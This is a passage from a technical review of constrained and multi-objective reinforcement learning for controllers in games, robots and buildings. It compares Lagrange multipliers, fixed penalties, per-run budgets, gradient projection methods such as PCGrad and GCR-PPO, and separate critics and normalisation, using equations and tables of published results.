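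$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $z_k$, $a_0$ is a constant, and $\lambda_0$ is the weight left for the main reward. With this change, learning stayed stable.

It also created a new problem. While the character is breaking several limits, their multipliers take up nearly all the weight, leaving almost none for the main reward. With five limits, the controller met all of them but failed entirely at navigation.

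Roy and colleagues therefore added success as a sixth constraint, requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of runs. They also let the main reward use the success constraint's multiplier whenever that was larger than $\lambda_0$. The controller then learned to navigate first and corrected its other behaviour afterwards. Averaged over five training runs of 10 million steps, it met all five behavioural limits and reached the goal:

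| Behaviour | Largest share of time allowed |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% |
| Off the ground | 40% |
| In lava | 1% |
| Above the speed limit | 1% |
| Below the minimum energy | 1% |

The method also worked with TD3 in place of SAC, and with four limits in a much larger game world, where training took up to 50 million steps.

The comparison with fixed penalties is not quite fair, because the constrained controllers trained for more than three times as long as any run in the 343-run sweep. Even so, one constrained run used about a hundredth of the sweep's total steps and handled two more requirements. Much of the constrained controllers' advantage came from the success constraint, and a designer could also have added a success bonus to the fixed penalties.

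### Comparisons on robots and buildings

Results on physical robots are encouraging. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for several legged robots and had to tune only one reward coefficient. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines a robot's task using only constraints and no reward. Its policy moved the robot into an upright pose and worked on the real machine, whereas policies trained on hand-designed rewards never reached the pose. The study does not claim that every possible reward would fail. Its results also depended on the algorithm, since a constrained version of PPO failed to learn the task.

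Building control offers closer comparisons. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation competition in which one controller runs the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of buildings it has not seen before. The competition score is a loss that weights discomfort at 0.6 and energy and carbon at 0.2 each.

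They first compared two versions of model predictive control that differed only in whether they enforced the temperature range as a limit or through a penalty. In theory, the two give the same commands if the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight exceeds the shadow price, the rate at which the objective worsens as the limit tightens. The results, in thousandths per step, agree with the theory.

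| Treatment of the temperature range | Loss, 30 training scenarios | Loss, 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty, weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty, weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

An engineer who tuned the weight on the training scenarios would choose 10,000. On the new buildings, that weight performed 3.9% worse than imposing the limit directly, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix's climate, because the shadow price varies with the building and the weather. This comparison involved no learning, so the weight alone caused the worse performance.

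Chen and colleagues then trained PPO in three ways. The first used the competition's reward, with its fixed penalty for discomfort. The second adjusted that penalty with a Lagrange multiplier. The third used a model of the building to replace each proposed action with the nearest one predicted to keep the rooms within range. The table shows total loss, again in thousandths per step, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

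| Method | 0.4 million steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 49.9 (5.7) | 48.7 (10.1) | 47.1 (21.2) |
| Lagrange multiplier | 46.6 (2.2) | 37.8 (0.6) | 28.0 (1.6) |
| Corrected actions | 43.7 (0.10) | 40.0 (0.12) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Correcting the actions kept the rooms comfortable from the start, but energy use and emissions later rose for reasons that Chen and colleagues could not identify. The multiplier version ended with the lowest loss. The fixed penalty never kept the rooms reliably comfortable, although its weight was about four times their estimate of the shadow price. The best policy for that reward would have kept the rooms comfortable, so PPO failed to find that policy.

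This favours the multiplier but does not show why it helped. In the two long runs, the multiplier rose from 1 to 50 in one and 61 in the other, and never settled. Chen and colleagues did not try a fixed weight of 50, which might have done as well. The later columns also rest on only two runs per method. All three learned controllers did far worse than the conventional one, model predictive control with limits. On the competition's hidden buildings, the best learned controller had a loss of 0.0354, compared with 0.0119 for the conventional one.

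### Why multipliers oscillate

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the multiplier update is a form of integral control. The multiplier adds up past violations, just as the integral term of a PID controller adds up past errors. If the reactor runs too hot for many rounds of training, the multiplier keeps rising and is at its highest when the temperature falls to the limit. Training therefore keeps pushing the temperature down, and the reactor runs cooler than it needs to. The multiplier falls during this period until it is too low to prevent violations, and they return.

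A simplified model makes the cause clear. Let $e$ be the excess over the limit and $\lambda^*$ the correct multiplier, and suppose training reduces the excess in proportion to how far the multiplier is above $\lambda^*$:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -a(\lambda - \lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta e \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -a\eta\, e.$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the swings never die out. If the learner instead pays a price of $\lambda + Ke$, which responds to the present excess as well as the past, the equation becomes

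$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -a\eta\, e - aK\frac{de}{dt},$$

and the new term acts as friction. Stooke and colleagues added a proportional term of this kind, along with a derivative term that responds to how fast the violation is changing. They reported better results on a set of simulated robot tasks and less sensitivity to settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) generalises the idea by estimating disturbances and compensating for them, so far only in simulation.

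The multipliers' learning rate still has to be chosen carefully. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) reports that raising it can badly damage performance, and recommends setting it far below the policy's. In their smaller game, Roy and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher than the policy's, though with normalised multipliers and a tenth as many updates. Engineers may therefore have to tune this rate even though they no longer have to tune reward weights.

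Oscillation also makes it risky to stop training and install the current policy. A policy saved while violations are high will break the limit, and one saved during the opposite swing will be too cautious. The engineer can test many saved policies and keep one that passes, but sometimes none will. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed this with the patrolling robot that must divide its time equally among three regions. During training, its policy kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it at once. Neither behaviour met the requirements, although the average over time did.

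The network responded slowly to changes in the multiplier, which made the swings larger. In one instance, the multiplier passed the value at which the robot should change its behaviour after about 382,000 short runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. If exactly one policy is optimal for the correct multipliers, the policies approach it as the multipliers settle, but they can fail to converge when several policies tie.

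### Multipliers that keep changing in operation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make use of it. Their controller receives the multipliers as an input alongside the state of the plant, and the method has two phases:

1. In training, the program draws many combinations of states and multipliers, and the policy learns to maximise the weighted reward for each. This is much like training a policy that takes the engineer's preferred weights as an input.
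2. In operation, the network no longer changes, but the multipliers do. After every $T_0$ steps, the program compares what the controller achieved with what each requirement demands.

If requirement $i$ calls for an average reward of at least $c_i$, the update is

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_i - \frac{\eta}{T_0}\sum_{t}\left(r_i(s_t,a_t) - c_i\right)\right),$$

with the sum taken over the last $T_0$ steps. The multiplier serves as a memory of how far the robot has fallen behind. When the robot has neglected a region for long enough, that region's multiplier rises until the policy sends it there. The policy already knows how to respond to every multiplier, so it switches without having to learn anything.

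Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability one, and that the main objective comes close to its best possible value, and closer with smaller steps. They assumed that some policy meets every requirement by a margin and that the network has learned the best policy for every setting of the multipliers. In a larger test, a robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

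*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates multipliers after training, but caps them at the largest tested value up to which the controller still earns at least 75% of its unconstrained return. Setting that threshold means deciding in advance how much performance to give up for safety, which is the kind of judgement that constraints were supposed to make unnecessary.

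### Limits on the average and limits on every run

A guarantee about long-run averages suits a monthly emissions allowance but not a requirement to avoid collisions. If a controller may spend an average of 1% of its time in violation, it can comply throughout nine runs and spend 10% of the tenth in violation.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports that constrained policies for a simulated double pendulum prioritized the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average violation was acceptable, but the violations in many individual runs were not.

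Their solution is to give every run its own budget and show the controller how much is left. With $l$ as the safety cost of a step and $d$ as the budget, the extra state variable is

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - l(s_t, a_t), \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The controller incurs its usual task cost while the remaining budget $z$ is at least zero, and a large fixed cost $n$ at every step after $z$ falls below zero. If a reactor is allowed ten minutes above its normal temperature per batch, its controller could use those minutes early and then run the reactor cautiously. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum controller, it left much of the budget unused and performed worse on its task.

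On a simpler pendulum, no test run exceeded the budget with PPO, SAC or a third algorithm, but some runs with the Lagrangian version of each did. With five trained controllers and 100 runs each, finding no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about one run in 170. On a harder navigation task, a few runs exceeded the budget.

The method addresses the objection about averages by turning the constraint back into a reward, using a state that records enough of the past. It also reintroduces a number to tune, $n$, which in theory should be infinite. In the double-pendulum tests, raising $n$ to 100 reduced the number of bad runs, but values of 10,000 and above increased it, probably because such large values disrupted training. Sootla and colleagues did not test several budgets at once.

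### Limits that must hold in every state

A budget of zero would forbid all violations, but one multiplier for the whole plant is a poor way to enforce that. It applies the same price on an empty road as just behind a lorry, so the car may be too timid in one place and too bold in the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore impose a separate limit for every starting state $x$:

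$$F^\pi(x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(x_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $c$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The sum is zero only if the plant never becomes unsafe. Each state needs its own multiplier, and since there are infinitely many states, a neural network supplies the multiplier $\lambda(x)$.

Earlier multiplier networks oscillated even more than single multipliers. When training raises the multiplier at a hazard, the network also raises it at safe states nearby. When the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network may forget that the place is dangerous. Zhang and colleagues made two changes. They added a quadratic penalty, so that where the limit is in force the learner pays

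$$\lambda(x)F^\pi(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}F^\pi(x)^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $\lambda + \rho F$, a penalty weight that responds immediately to the current violation, like the friction term in the spring model. They also now calculate the value each multiplier should have next, $\max(\lambda + \rho F, 0)$, and train the network to reproduce it, rather than nudging the network's parameters in the direction of each violation.

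Across eight simulated robot tasks with five training runs each, the method had the best overall balance of return and safety of the eight algorithms compared. Its curves were much steadier than those of the earlier multiplier network, and they became less steady when Zhang and colleagues removed the second change. The learned multipliers also made physical sense, since the region of high multipliers around an obstacle grew as the robot moved faster and needed more distance to brake.

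However, the experiments did not enforce the strict limit. To avoid excessive caution, Zhang and colleagues allowed $F$ to reach 0.1, and they estimated it as an average over the policy's random actions. A state with a one-in-ten chance of a single, immediate unsafe step would meet this looser limit. Their convergence proof also assumes that return and safety are convex functions of the policy. Few real plants would satisfy this assumption, and it fails for tasks such as parking around an obstacle.

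### Limits that cannot all be met

A set of limits may also be impossible to meet. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, where a heat pump had to keep a simulated house in Brussels within temperature bounds using as little electricity as possible. They trained SAC and DDPG with twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2, tuning the other settings separately for each weight, and compared them with Lagrangian versions that allowed no violation.

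The house had no cooling and sometimes started a run outside the bounds, so some violation was unavoidable and the multiplier could only rise. It reached its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. Liebeskind and colleagues then trained ordinary controllers with a fixed weight of 100 to see whether the constraint made any difference. The table gives violations in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour.

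| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Model predictive control, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Model predictive control, limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |

With DDPG, the controller with the fixed weight of 100 had less than half the violations of the Lagrangian controller, and the difference in their energy use was within the variation between runs. Model predictive control with a limit used less energy than either Lagrangian learner and violated the bounds less, though it had better information about the house and its occupants.

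Supporters of constraints can reply that the fault lay in the specification. Liebeskind and colleagues note that a small positive allowance would let the multiplier settle, but that changes the requirement. A recovery requirement, which gives the controller time to bring the house within bounds, would deal with the bad starts but not with overheating. Conventional controllers also need a rule for limits that are impossible to meet. In that situation, Chen and colleagues' model predictive controller minimised the violation first and the cost second.

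An engineer can tell from a multiplier that keeps climbing that something is wrong, though not what, whereas a fixed weight gives no such sign. In Chen and colleagues' PPO runs the multiplier also kept climbing, yet the version with corrected actions kept discomfort below the same limit in tests. This suggests that the limit was probably achievable and the learner had failed to meet it.

### Whether a multiplier is only another weight

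During training, a multiplier acts as a penalty weight, so *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a study of robot walking, groups constrained methods by whether their penalty weights are fixed or adaptive. A fixed weight gave roughly the same result in the heated house, and an engineer might prefer to choose one large weight to avoid oscillation. But a weight large enough to be safe for every plant may be too large to train with. According to *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025), a penalty is sure to reproduce the constrained solution only if it exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier, which the engineer does not know beforehand, and an excessive penalty can make learning unstable.

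A better argument for constraints is that a limit keeps its meaning when the plant changes. The allowed temperature is the same in Phoenix and Denver, but the reward weight needed to enforce it differs. Chen and colleagues' results with model predictive control support this argument. An ordinary Lagrangian controller gets only part of the benefit, because its multiplier suits the buildings it trained on and stays fixed in a new one unless the controller keeps updating it during operation.

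*Position* (2025) argues for using constraints throughout deep learning. It concedes that constraints make training harder and that a network may meet a limit on its training data but break it elsewhere. It responds that penalties generalise no better, and that convenience is a poor reason to turn a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off. It accepts penalties for preferences that have no clear threshold.

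Comfort may be such a preference. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their scores with less weight on comfort, the penalty scored better than the limit once that weight fell below about 0.15, the estimated shadow price. At a weight of 0.006, the best penalty scored 28% better. By that measure, a controller that held the temperature limit regardless of energy use was wasting energy on comfort that the occupants hardly valued.

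## The view that the learning algorithm is at fault

In the simulated buildings, the best policy for the fixed-penalty reward would have kept the rooms comfortable, but PPO never found it. A good reward is not enough if the algorithm learns badly from it. Likewise, four algorithms trained on the same cost made the same reactor respond in four different ways, and TD3 mastered a task in some runs but failed in others. Some researchers trace such failures to the way algorithms combine requirements during training. An ordinary learner receives only the total reward, which does not show whether an action helped or hurt a particular requirement.

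Suppose that, after weighting, braking has an advantage of +1 for distance and −0.9 for speed, or +0.1 in total. A second action has an advantage of +0.1 for distance and 0 for speed. Training on the total treats the two actions alike, which would be right if the estimates were perfect, since both raise the weighted return by the same amount. But the estimates come from noisy runs, and an error of 15% in either of braking's two advantages can turn its total negative, while the same error leaves the second action's total positive.

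### Gradient conflict

Training improves a policy by making many small changes to its network's parameters. Each requirement has a gradient, which is the direction of change that raises that requirement's return fastest. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90°, because a small step along either one then lowers the other requirement's return.

Take a network with only two parameters and these gradients for two requirements:

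$$g_1 = (2,\,0), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\,1).$$

The dot product of the two gradients is −2, and a negative dot product means they conflict. An ordinary learner adds the gradients and moves in the direction (1, 1). For a small step, a requirement's progress is the dot product of its gradient with the update, which is 2 for the first requirement and 0 for the second.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. Their method, PCGrad, projects each gradient off the other:

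$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2 = (1,\,1), \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1 = (0,\,1).$$

The new update is (1, 2). Progress is now 2 on the first requirement and 1 on the second, so both improve.

This comparison overstates the benefit of projection, because the projected update is also longer. Total progress rises from 2 to 3, but progress per unit of length falls from 1.41 to 1.34, because the plain sum is the direction in which the total rises fastest. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict is harmless by itself, but argue that it becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objective curves sharply. A step of realistic size then improves the dominant objective less, and worsens the other more, than expected from the gradients. In their experiments, projection improved multi-task reinforcement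 learning, in which one network learns several separate tasks, by more than 30 percentage points.

Projection can also stop too early. For two convex objectives, Yu and colleagues proved that it reaches either the optimum of the sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. With gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 0), the plain update (1, 0) would still raise the total, but both projected gradients are zero. They consider exact opposition unlikely in practice because gradients estimated from samples are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general.

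Conflict is common in control tasks. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the gradients of two objectives often opposed each other in 30% to 55% of training steps, and more often as the policies approached the Pareto front. However, perfect training would produce the same rise. At the best policy for given weights, no small change can increase the weighted sum, so

$$w_1 \nabla J_1 + w_2 \nabla J_2 = 0.$$

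Unless both gradients are zero, they point in exactly opposite directions. Frequent conflict may therefore mean that the controller has reached the trade-off set by its weights, so conflict alone is not evidence of bad learning.

### Normalised advantages

Many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch of training data before they update the policy. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula,

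$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A - \bar{A}}{\sigma_A},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the batch average and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviation. If the reward has several terms, $A$ is the sum of their advantages and they all share one $\sigma_A$.

If two independent terms have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their variances add, so $\sigma_A = \sqrt{100 + 1} \approx 10.05$ and the smaller term contributes about 1% of the variance. After normalisation, the smaller term has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, whereas it would have 1 if it were normalised on its own.

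Dividing by 10.05 does not change the ten-to-one ratio between the terms. The smaller term is hard to learn from because variation in the larger one acts as noise. To estimate an effect of size 1 with a standard error of 0.5, a learner needs about 4 samples if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but about 400 if it has a standard deviation of 10.

The obvious remedy is to normalise each term separately before adding them, so that each supplies half the variance, but this also discards the scale that the engineer chose. If the engineer multiplies the distance term by 10, its advantage and its standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the update stays the same. The effective weights instead depend on how much each term varies, and they change during training.

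Normalising each advantage separately can also amplify noise. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* points out that advantages should shrink as a policy nears its optimum, and that dividing by a small standard deviation turns estimation errors into large updates. If a car almost always kept its distance, its distance advantages would differ only slightly, and separate normalisation would enlarge those differences to match the ones for speed.

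The same problem arises when language models are trained with several rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that when two rewards are weighted equally and summed, answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive identical advantages. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adopts this method because normalising with a shared denominator lets the reward with the largest scale dominate.

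### Separate critics

Normalising terms separately requires a separate advantage for each, and therefore a critic that predicts each term's return. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for a four-legged robot with an arm, which has to walk while its gripper follows a path. Walking favours a level body, but tilting the body extends the arm's reach.

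The researchers divided the reward terms into three groups, for walking, arm control and the timing of foot contacts, and gave each group its own critic. They then used PPO to train one policy on the sum of the three normalised advantages. To test how much the reward weights mattered, they multiplied all the walking rewards or all the arm rewards by 5 or 10. This made little difference with separate critics, but with a single critic the policy learned only the task with the larger rewards.

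Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because separate normalisation cancels any factor applied to a whole group. The test does not show whether separate critics would help without separate normalisation. The cancellation also means that an engineer cannot make walking matter more than arm control in the usual way, by scaling up all the walking rewards. Engineers still have to tune the weights within the three groups, which contain 21 reward weights ranging in size from 0.00001 to 400.

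The controller worked on the physical robot, where the gripper's position error was about 1.7 cm on slow straight lines and 7.3 cm on the fastest semicircle. In simulation, with the robot walking and the gripper following straight lines, the error was 0.9 cm, compared with 2.0 cm for a model predictive controller. These results cannot be attributed to the separate critics alone, because the design also used a new form of command that specifies the gripper's velocity.

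Other designs keep a weight for each group. *PUMA* (2026), a study of four-legged robots crossing obstacles, uses separate critics for tracking, footholds and regularisation (penalties that keep movement realistic), but combines their advantages with weights of 3, 1.5 and 1. This lets the engineer prioritise some groups over others, but the engineer has to choose the three weights.

### Limits on each objective's influence

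Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, had earlier proposed a way to express priorities that does not depend on the scale of the rewards. The engineer sets a limit on how far each objective may change the policy in one update. The method extends an actor-critic algorithm called maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), and each update works as follows:

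1. A separate critic predicts the return $Q_k$ for each objective $k$.
2. For each objective, the algorithm computes an improved version of the current policy,
$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{old}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right).$$
3. It chooses $\eta_k$ so that $q_k$ differs from the current policy by no more than a limit $\varepsilon_k$. The measure is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
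4. It trains the policy network to match all the improved versions at once.

If the engineer multiplies one reward by 20, $Q_k$ and $\eta_k$ both grow by a factor of 20, and $q_k$ does not change. Abdolmaleki and colleagues demonstrated this in a small problem with three actions and two objectives. A weighted learner with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 favoured the second objective until the researchers multiplied the first reward by 20. This raised the first objective's effective weight to 2, and the learner switched to the action best for that objective. The learner with influence limits kept its original choice.

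They then trained many policies with different weights or limits and compared the resulting Pareto fronts by hypervolume. The learner that used weights also had a separate critic for each objective.

| Task | Weighted sum | Influence limits |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, halfway through training | 1.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Humanoid running, end of training | 6.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Humanoid running, energy penalty ten times larger | 26 million | 69 million |
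| Robot hand pressing a block gently | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial gently | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand lifting and turning a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The influence limits helped most when the rewards had very different scales. On the running task they mainly sped up learning, since their large lead halfway through training had shrunk to 11% by the end. They did not help on the peg task, where the objectives support each other.

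The separate critics seem to have mattered more than the influence limits. On humanoid running, an ordinary MPO learner, with one critic trained on the weighted total, reached a hypervolume of 2.2 million. Separate critics raised this about twelvefold, to the 26 million in the table, and the influence limits raised it by a further factor of 2.7, to 69 million.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg into a hole while keeping the force on its wrist low. The learner with weighted objectives concentrated on one objective at first, under both pairs of weights they tried. The learner with influence limits improved on both objectives from the start. It earned as much task reward as the weighted policy that put more emphasis on insertion, and kept the force as low as the one with more emphasis on gentleness. They trained only one policy per setting, so chance may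 account for part of the difference.

However, a limit on influence does not set a requirement, such as how much force the wrist may bear. It also has the same weakness as separate normalisation. When an objective is almost satisfied and all actions score nearly the same on it, $\eta_k$ falls until the remaining differences, including critic errors, use up the full $\varepsilon_k$.

### GCR-PPO

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) introduced GCR-PPO in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. The algorithm's critic makes a separate prediction for each reward term. GCR-PPO divides all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, which keeps the ratios between terms as the engineer set them. It then computes a gradient for each term and uses projection to remove conflicts between the gradients.

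Unlike PCGrad, GCR-PPO gives some reward terms priority over others. The engineer labels each term as part of the task, such as running forward, or as a regulariser, such as a penalty on motor torque. If a regulariser conflicts with a task term, the algorithm projects only the regulariser's gradient. If two terms in the same group conflict, it projects both gradients, as PCGrad does.

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 standard tasks in IsaacLab, a robot simulator from NVIDIA, training each method ten times per task. They added two tasks in which a humanoid has to run or throw while meeting several style targets, such as a certain hip height or energy use. They measured conflict as the average number of pairs of reward terms whose gradients were more than 90° apart. The table gives the change in total reward as the difference between the two methods' rewards divided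 by their average.

| Tasks | Average conflicting pairs | Average change with GCR-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard tasks | 0.2 to 0.9 | −0.4% |
| Six standard tasks | 1.2 to 4.6 | +4.7% |
| Digit humanoid walking and handling | 30.7 | +34.2% |
| Custom throwing | 1.2 | +2.6% |
| Custom running | 4.1 | +79.7% |

The average improvement over all 15 tasks was 9.5%, but it drops to about 4.4% without the custom running task. The median change on the 13 standard tasks was 1.0%. Across those tasks, the rank correlation between conflict and improvement was 0.74. The conflict measure also grows with the number of reward terms, so the correlation does not separate the effect of conflict from that of having many terms. Munn and colleagues also varied the style targets within each custom task and found no significant correlation there.

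They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | 13 standard tasks | Two custom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate critic outputs only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| With projection but no priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
| Full GCR-PPO | +4.6% | +41.2% |

On the standard tasks, projection without priorities did as well as the full method. On the custom tasks, it improved running by 30.5% but made throwing 65% worse. The large gains on the custom tasks depended on the engineer's labels, which contain information that ordinary PPO did not have.

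The priorities can also change which trade-off the controller learns. When one task term conflicts with one regulariser, projection puts the regulariser's gradient at right angles to the task gradient, so the two cannot cancel. With exact gradients and small steps, training would keep improving the task until the task gradient vanished, however heavily the engineer had weighted the regulariser. A large weight on motor torque, for example, would no longer stop the robot from using more torque to run slightly faster. Noisy gradients soften this effect, but an engineer who labels energy or wear as a regulariser should still check it separately, because a higher total reward can hide a worse result on one term.

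### Where to combine the objectives

A learner with a separate advantage for each objective can add the advantages and compute one update, or compute a training loss for each objective and add the losses. The order matters in PPO because of clipping. PPO stops encouraging an action with a positive advantage once the action has become more than, say, 20% more likely than before the update, but it would still discourage the action if the advantage were negative.

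Suppose two objectives each have a weight of one half, and an action has an advantage of +1 for the first and −0.9 for the second, so the combined advantage is +0.05. If the action is already more than 20% more likely than before, PPO's clipping removes the update for that action. With separate losses, clipping removes only the first objective's contribution, and the second still contributes −0.45, which makes the action less likely. Ambadkar and colleagues proved that combining the advantages before clipping can give a different result from clipping each objective separately only when clipping is active and the advantages have opposite signs.

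They describe the first outcome as the loss of a valid learning signal. That is debatable, because this action is slightly better than average under the weighted objective, so there is no reason to discourage it. Separate clipping works more like an extra restraint on actions that are good for some objectives and bad for others.

The brake may still be useful. Ambadkar and colleagues trained weight-conditioned policies for 1.5 million steps with five random seeds and obtained these hypervolumes:

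| Simulated robot | Sum first | Normalise separately, then sum | Clip separately, then sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 123,000 | 125,000 | 130,000 |
| Four-legged robot | 153,000 | 160,000 | 191,000 |
| Humanoid | 150,000 | 267,000 | 376,000 |

They attribute most of the improvement to separate clipping, but on the humanoid, separate normalisation added 117,000 to the result and separate clipping added a further 109,000. Removing the part of their method that encourages different behaviour under different weights reduced the humanoid's result from 376,000 to 232,000.

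In October 2026, Huang and colleagues published a broader comparison. They trained a simulated humanoid to walk at a set speed and heading while the user adjusted the weights on five aspects of style: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. One version combined the objectives in the reward, one in the advantage and one in the loss, while a fourth kept the losses separate and used PCGrad. They trained each version for 1.2 billion steps with three random seeds, then repeated the first three in a second simulation framework with a different humanoid and different motion data.

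In the table, "response" is how strongly a style score rises with its own weight, and "side effects" is how much the other style scores change. The task score runs from 0 to 1.

| Framework and method | Hypervolume | Response | Side effects | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, reward | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.761 |
| First, advantage | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.409 |
| First, loss | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.414 |
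| First, loss with PCGrad | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.114 | 0.393 |
| Second, reward | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.870 |
| Second, advantage | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.865 |
| Second, loss | 0.290 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.858 |

No method was best overall. In the first framework, the plain sum of rewards gave about three times the hypervolume and nearly twice the task score of the other methods, but also larger side effects. In the second, combining the objectives later gave a larger hypervolume and smaller side effects, with almost no loss on the task. The result in the first framework shows that adding rewards does not always prevent a learner from balancing its objectives.

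The loss and PCGrad versions differ only in whether the learner removes conflicts between the gradients before adding them, so comparing the two tests projection directly. Their results were almost identical, so symmetric projection brought no visible benefit in this task. Huang and colleagues did not test GCR-PPO's priorities.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement with Ambadkar and colleagues, whose runs were 800 times shorter. Separating the objectives may mainly speed up early learning, which would also fit the shrinking lead of the influence limits on humanoid running. This remains a guess, because the two studies also used different tasks and different numbers of objectives.

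### Costs and limits of the repairs

Separate gradients take more computation. GCR-PPO slowed training by up to 54%, or about 47 minutes, and nearly all the extra time went into resolving conflicts. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of terms, from 45 pairs for ten terms to 190 for twenty. Munn and colleagues also report more variation between training runs, which matters to an engineer who can do only a few.

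Changing the learning algorithm helps little when the objectives mostly agree. GCR-PPO brought no average improvement on the six tasks with the least conflict, and it was significantly worse on one, a four-legged robot on rough ground. Abdolmaleki and colleagues had a similar result when a humanoid copied recorded movements, with five mostly aligned objectives. The weighted sum reached a slightly higher hypervolume than the influence limits, although the researchers judged its movements less natural.

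A plain sum may also do better than these comparisons suggest if it is tuned properly. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses matched or beat complex multi-task methods when training used standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, in tests that included reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialised methods work partly because they act as regularisation, which an engineer can add with less computation. Munn and colleagues partly guarded against an undertuned baseline by tuning the amount of exploration separately for PPO and GCR-PPO.

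Finally, a better learning algorithm does not correct a bad objective. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that gradient surgery repairs the updates but, like their own method, still optimises the weighted sum. Separate normalisation and GCR-PPO's priorities can shift the balance between terms, but neither sets a minimum for any requirement. The MathWorks cruise-control reward, for example, gives its maximum to a car that follows another steadily at an unsafe distance. No term in that reward penalises the short gap, so the terms do not conflict, and a better algorithm would only learn to follow too closely more reliably.

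## What industrial use has shown and what evidence is still missing

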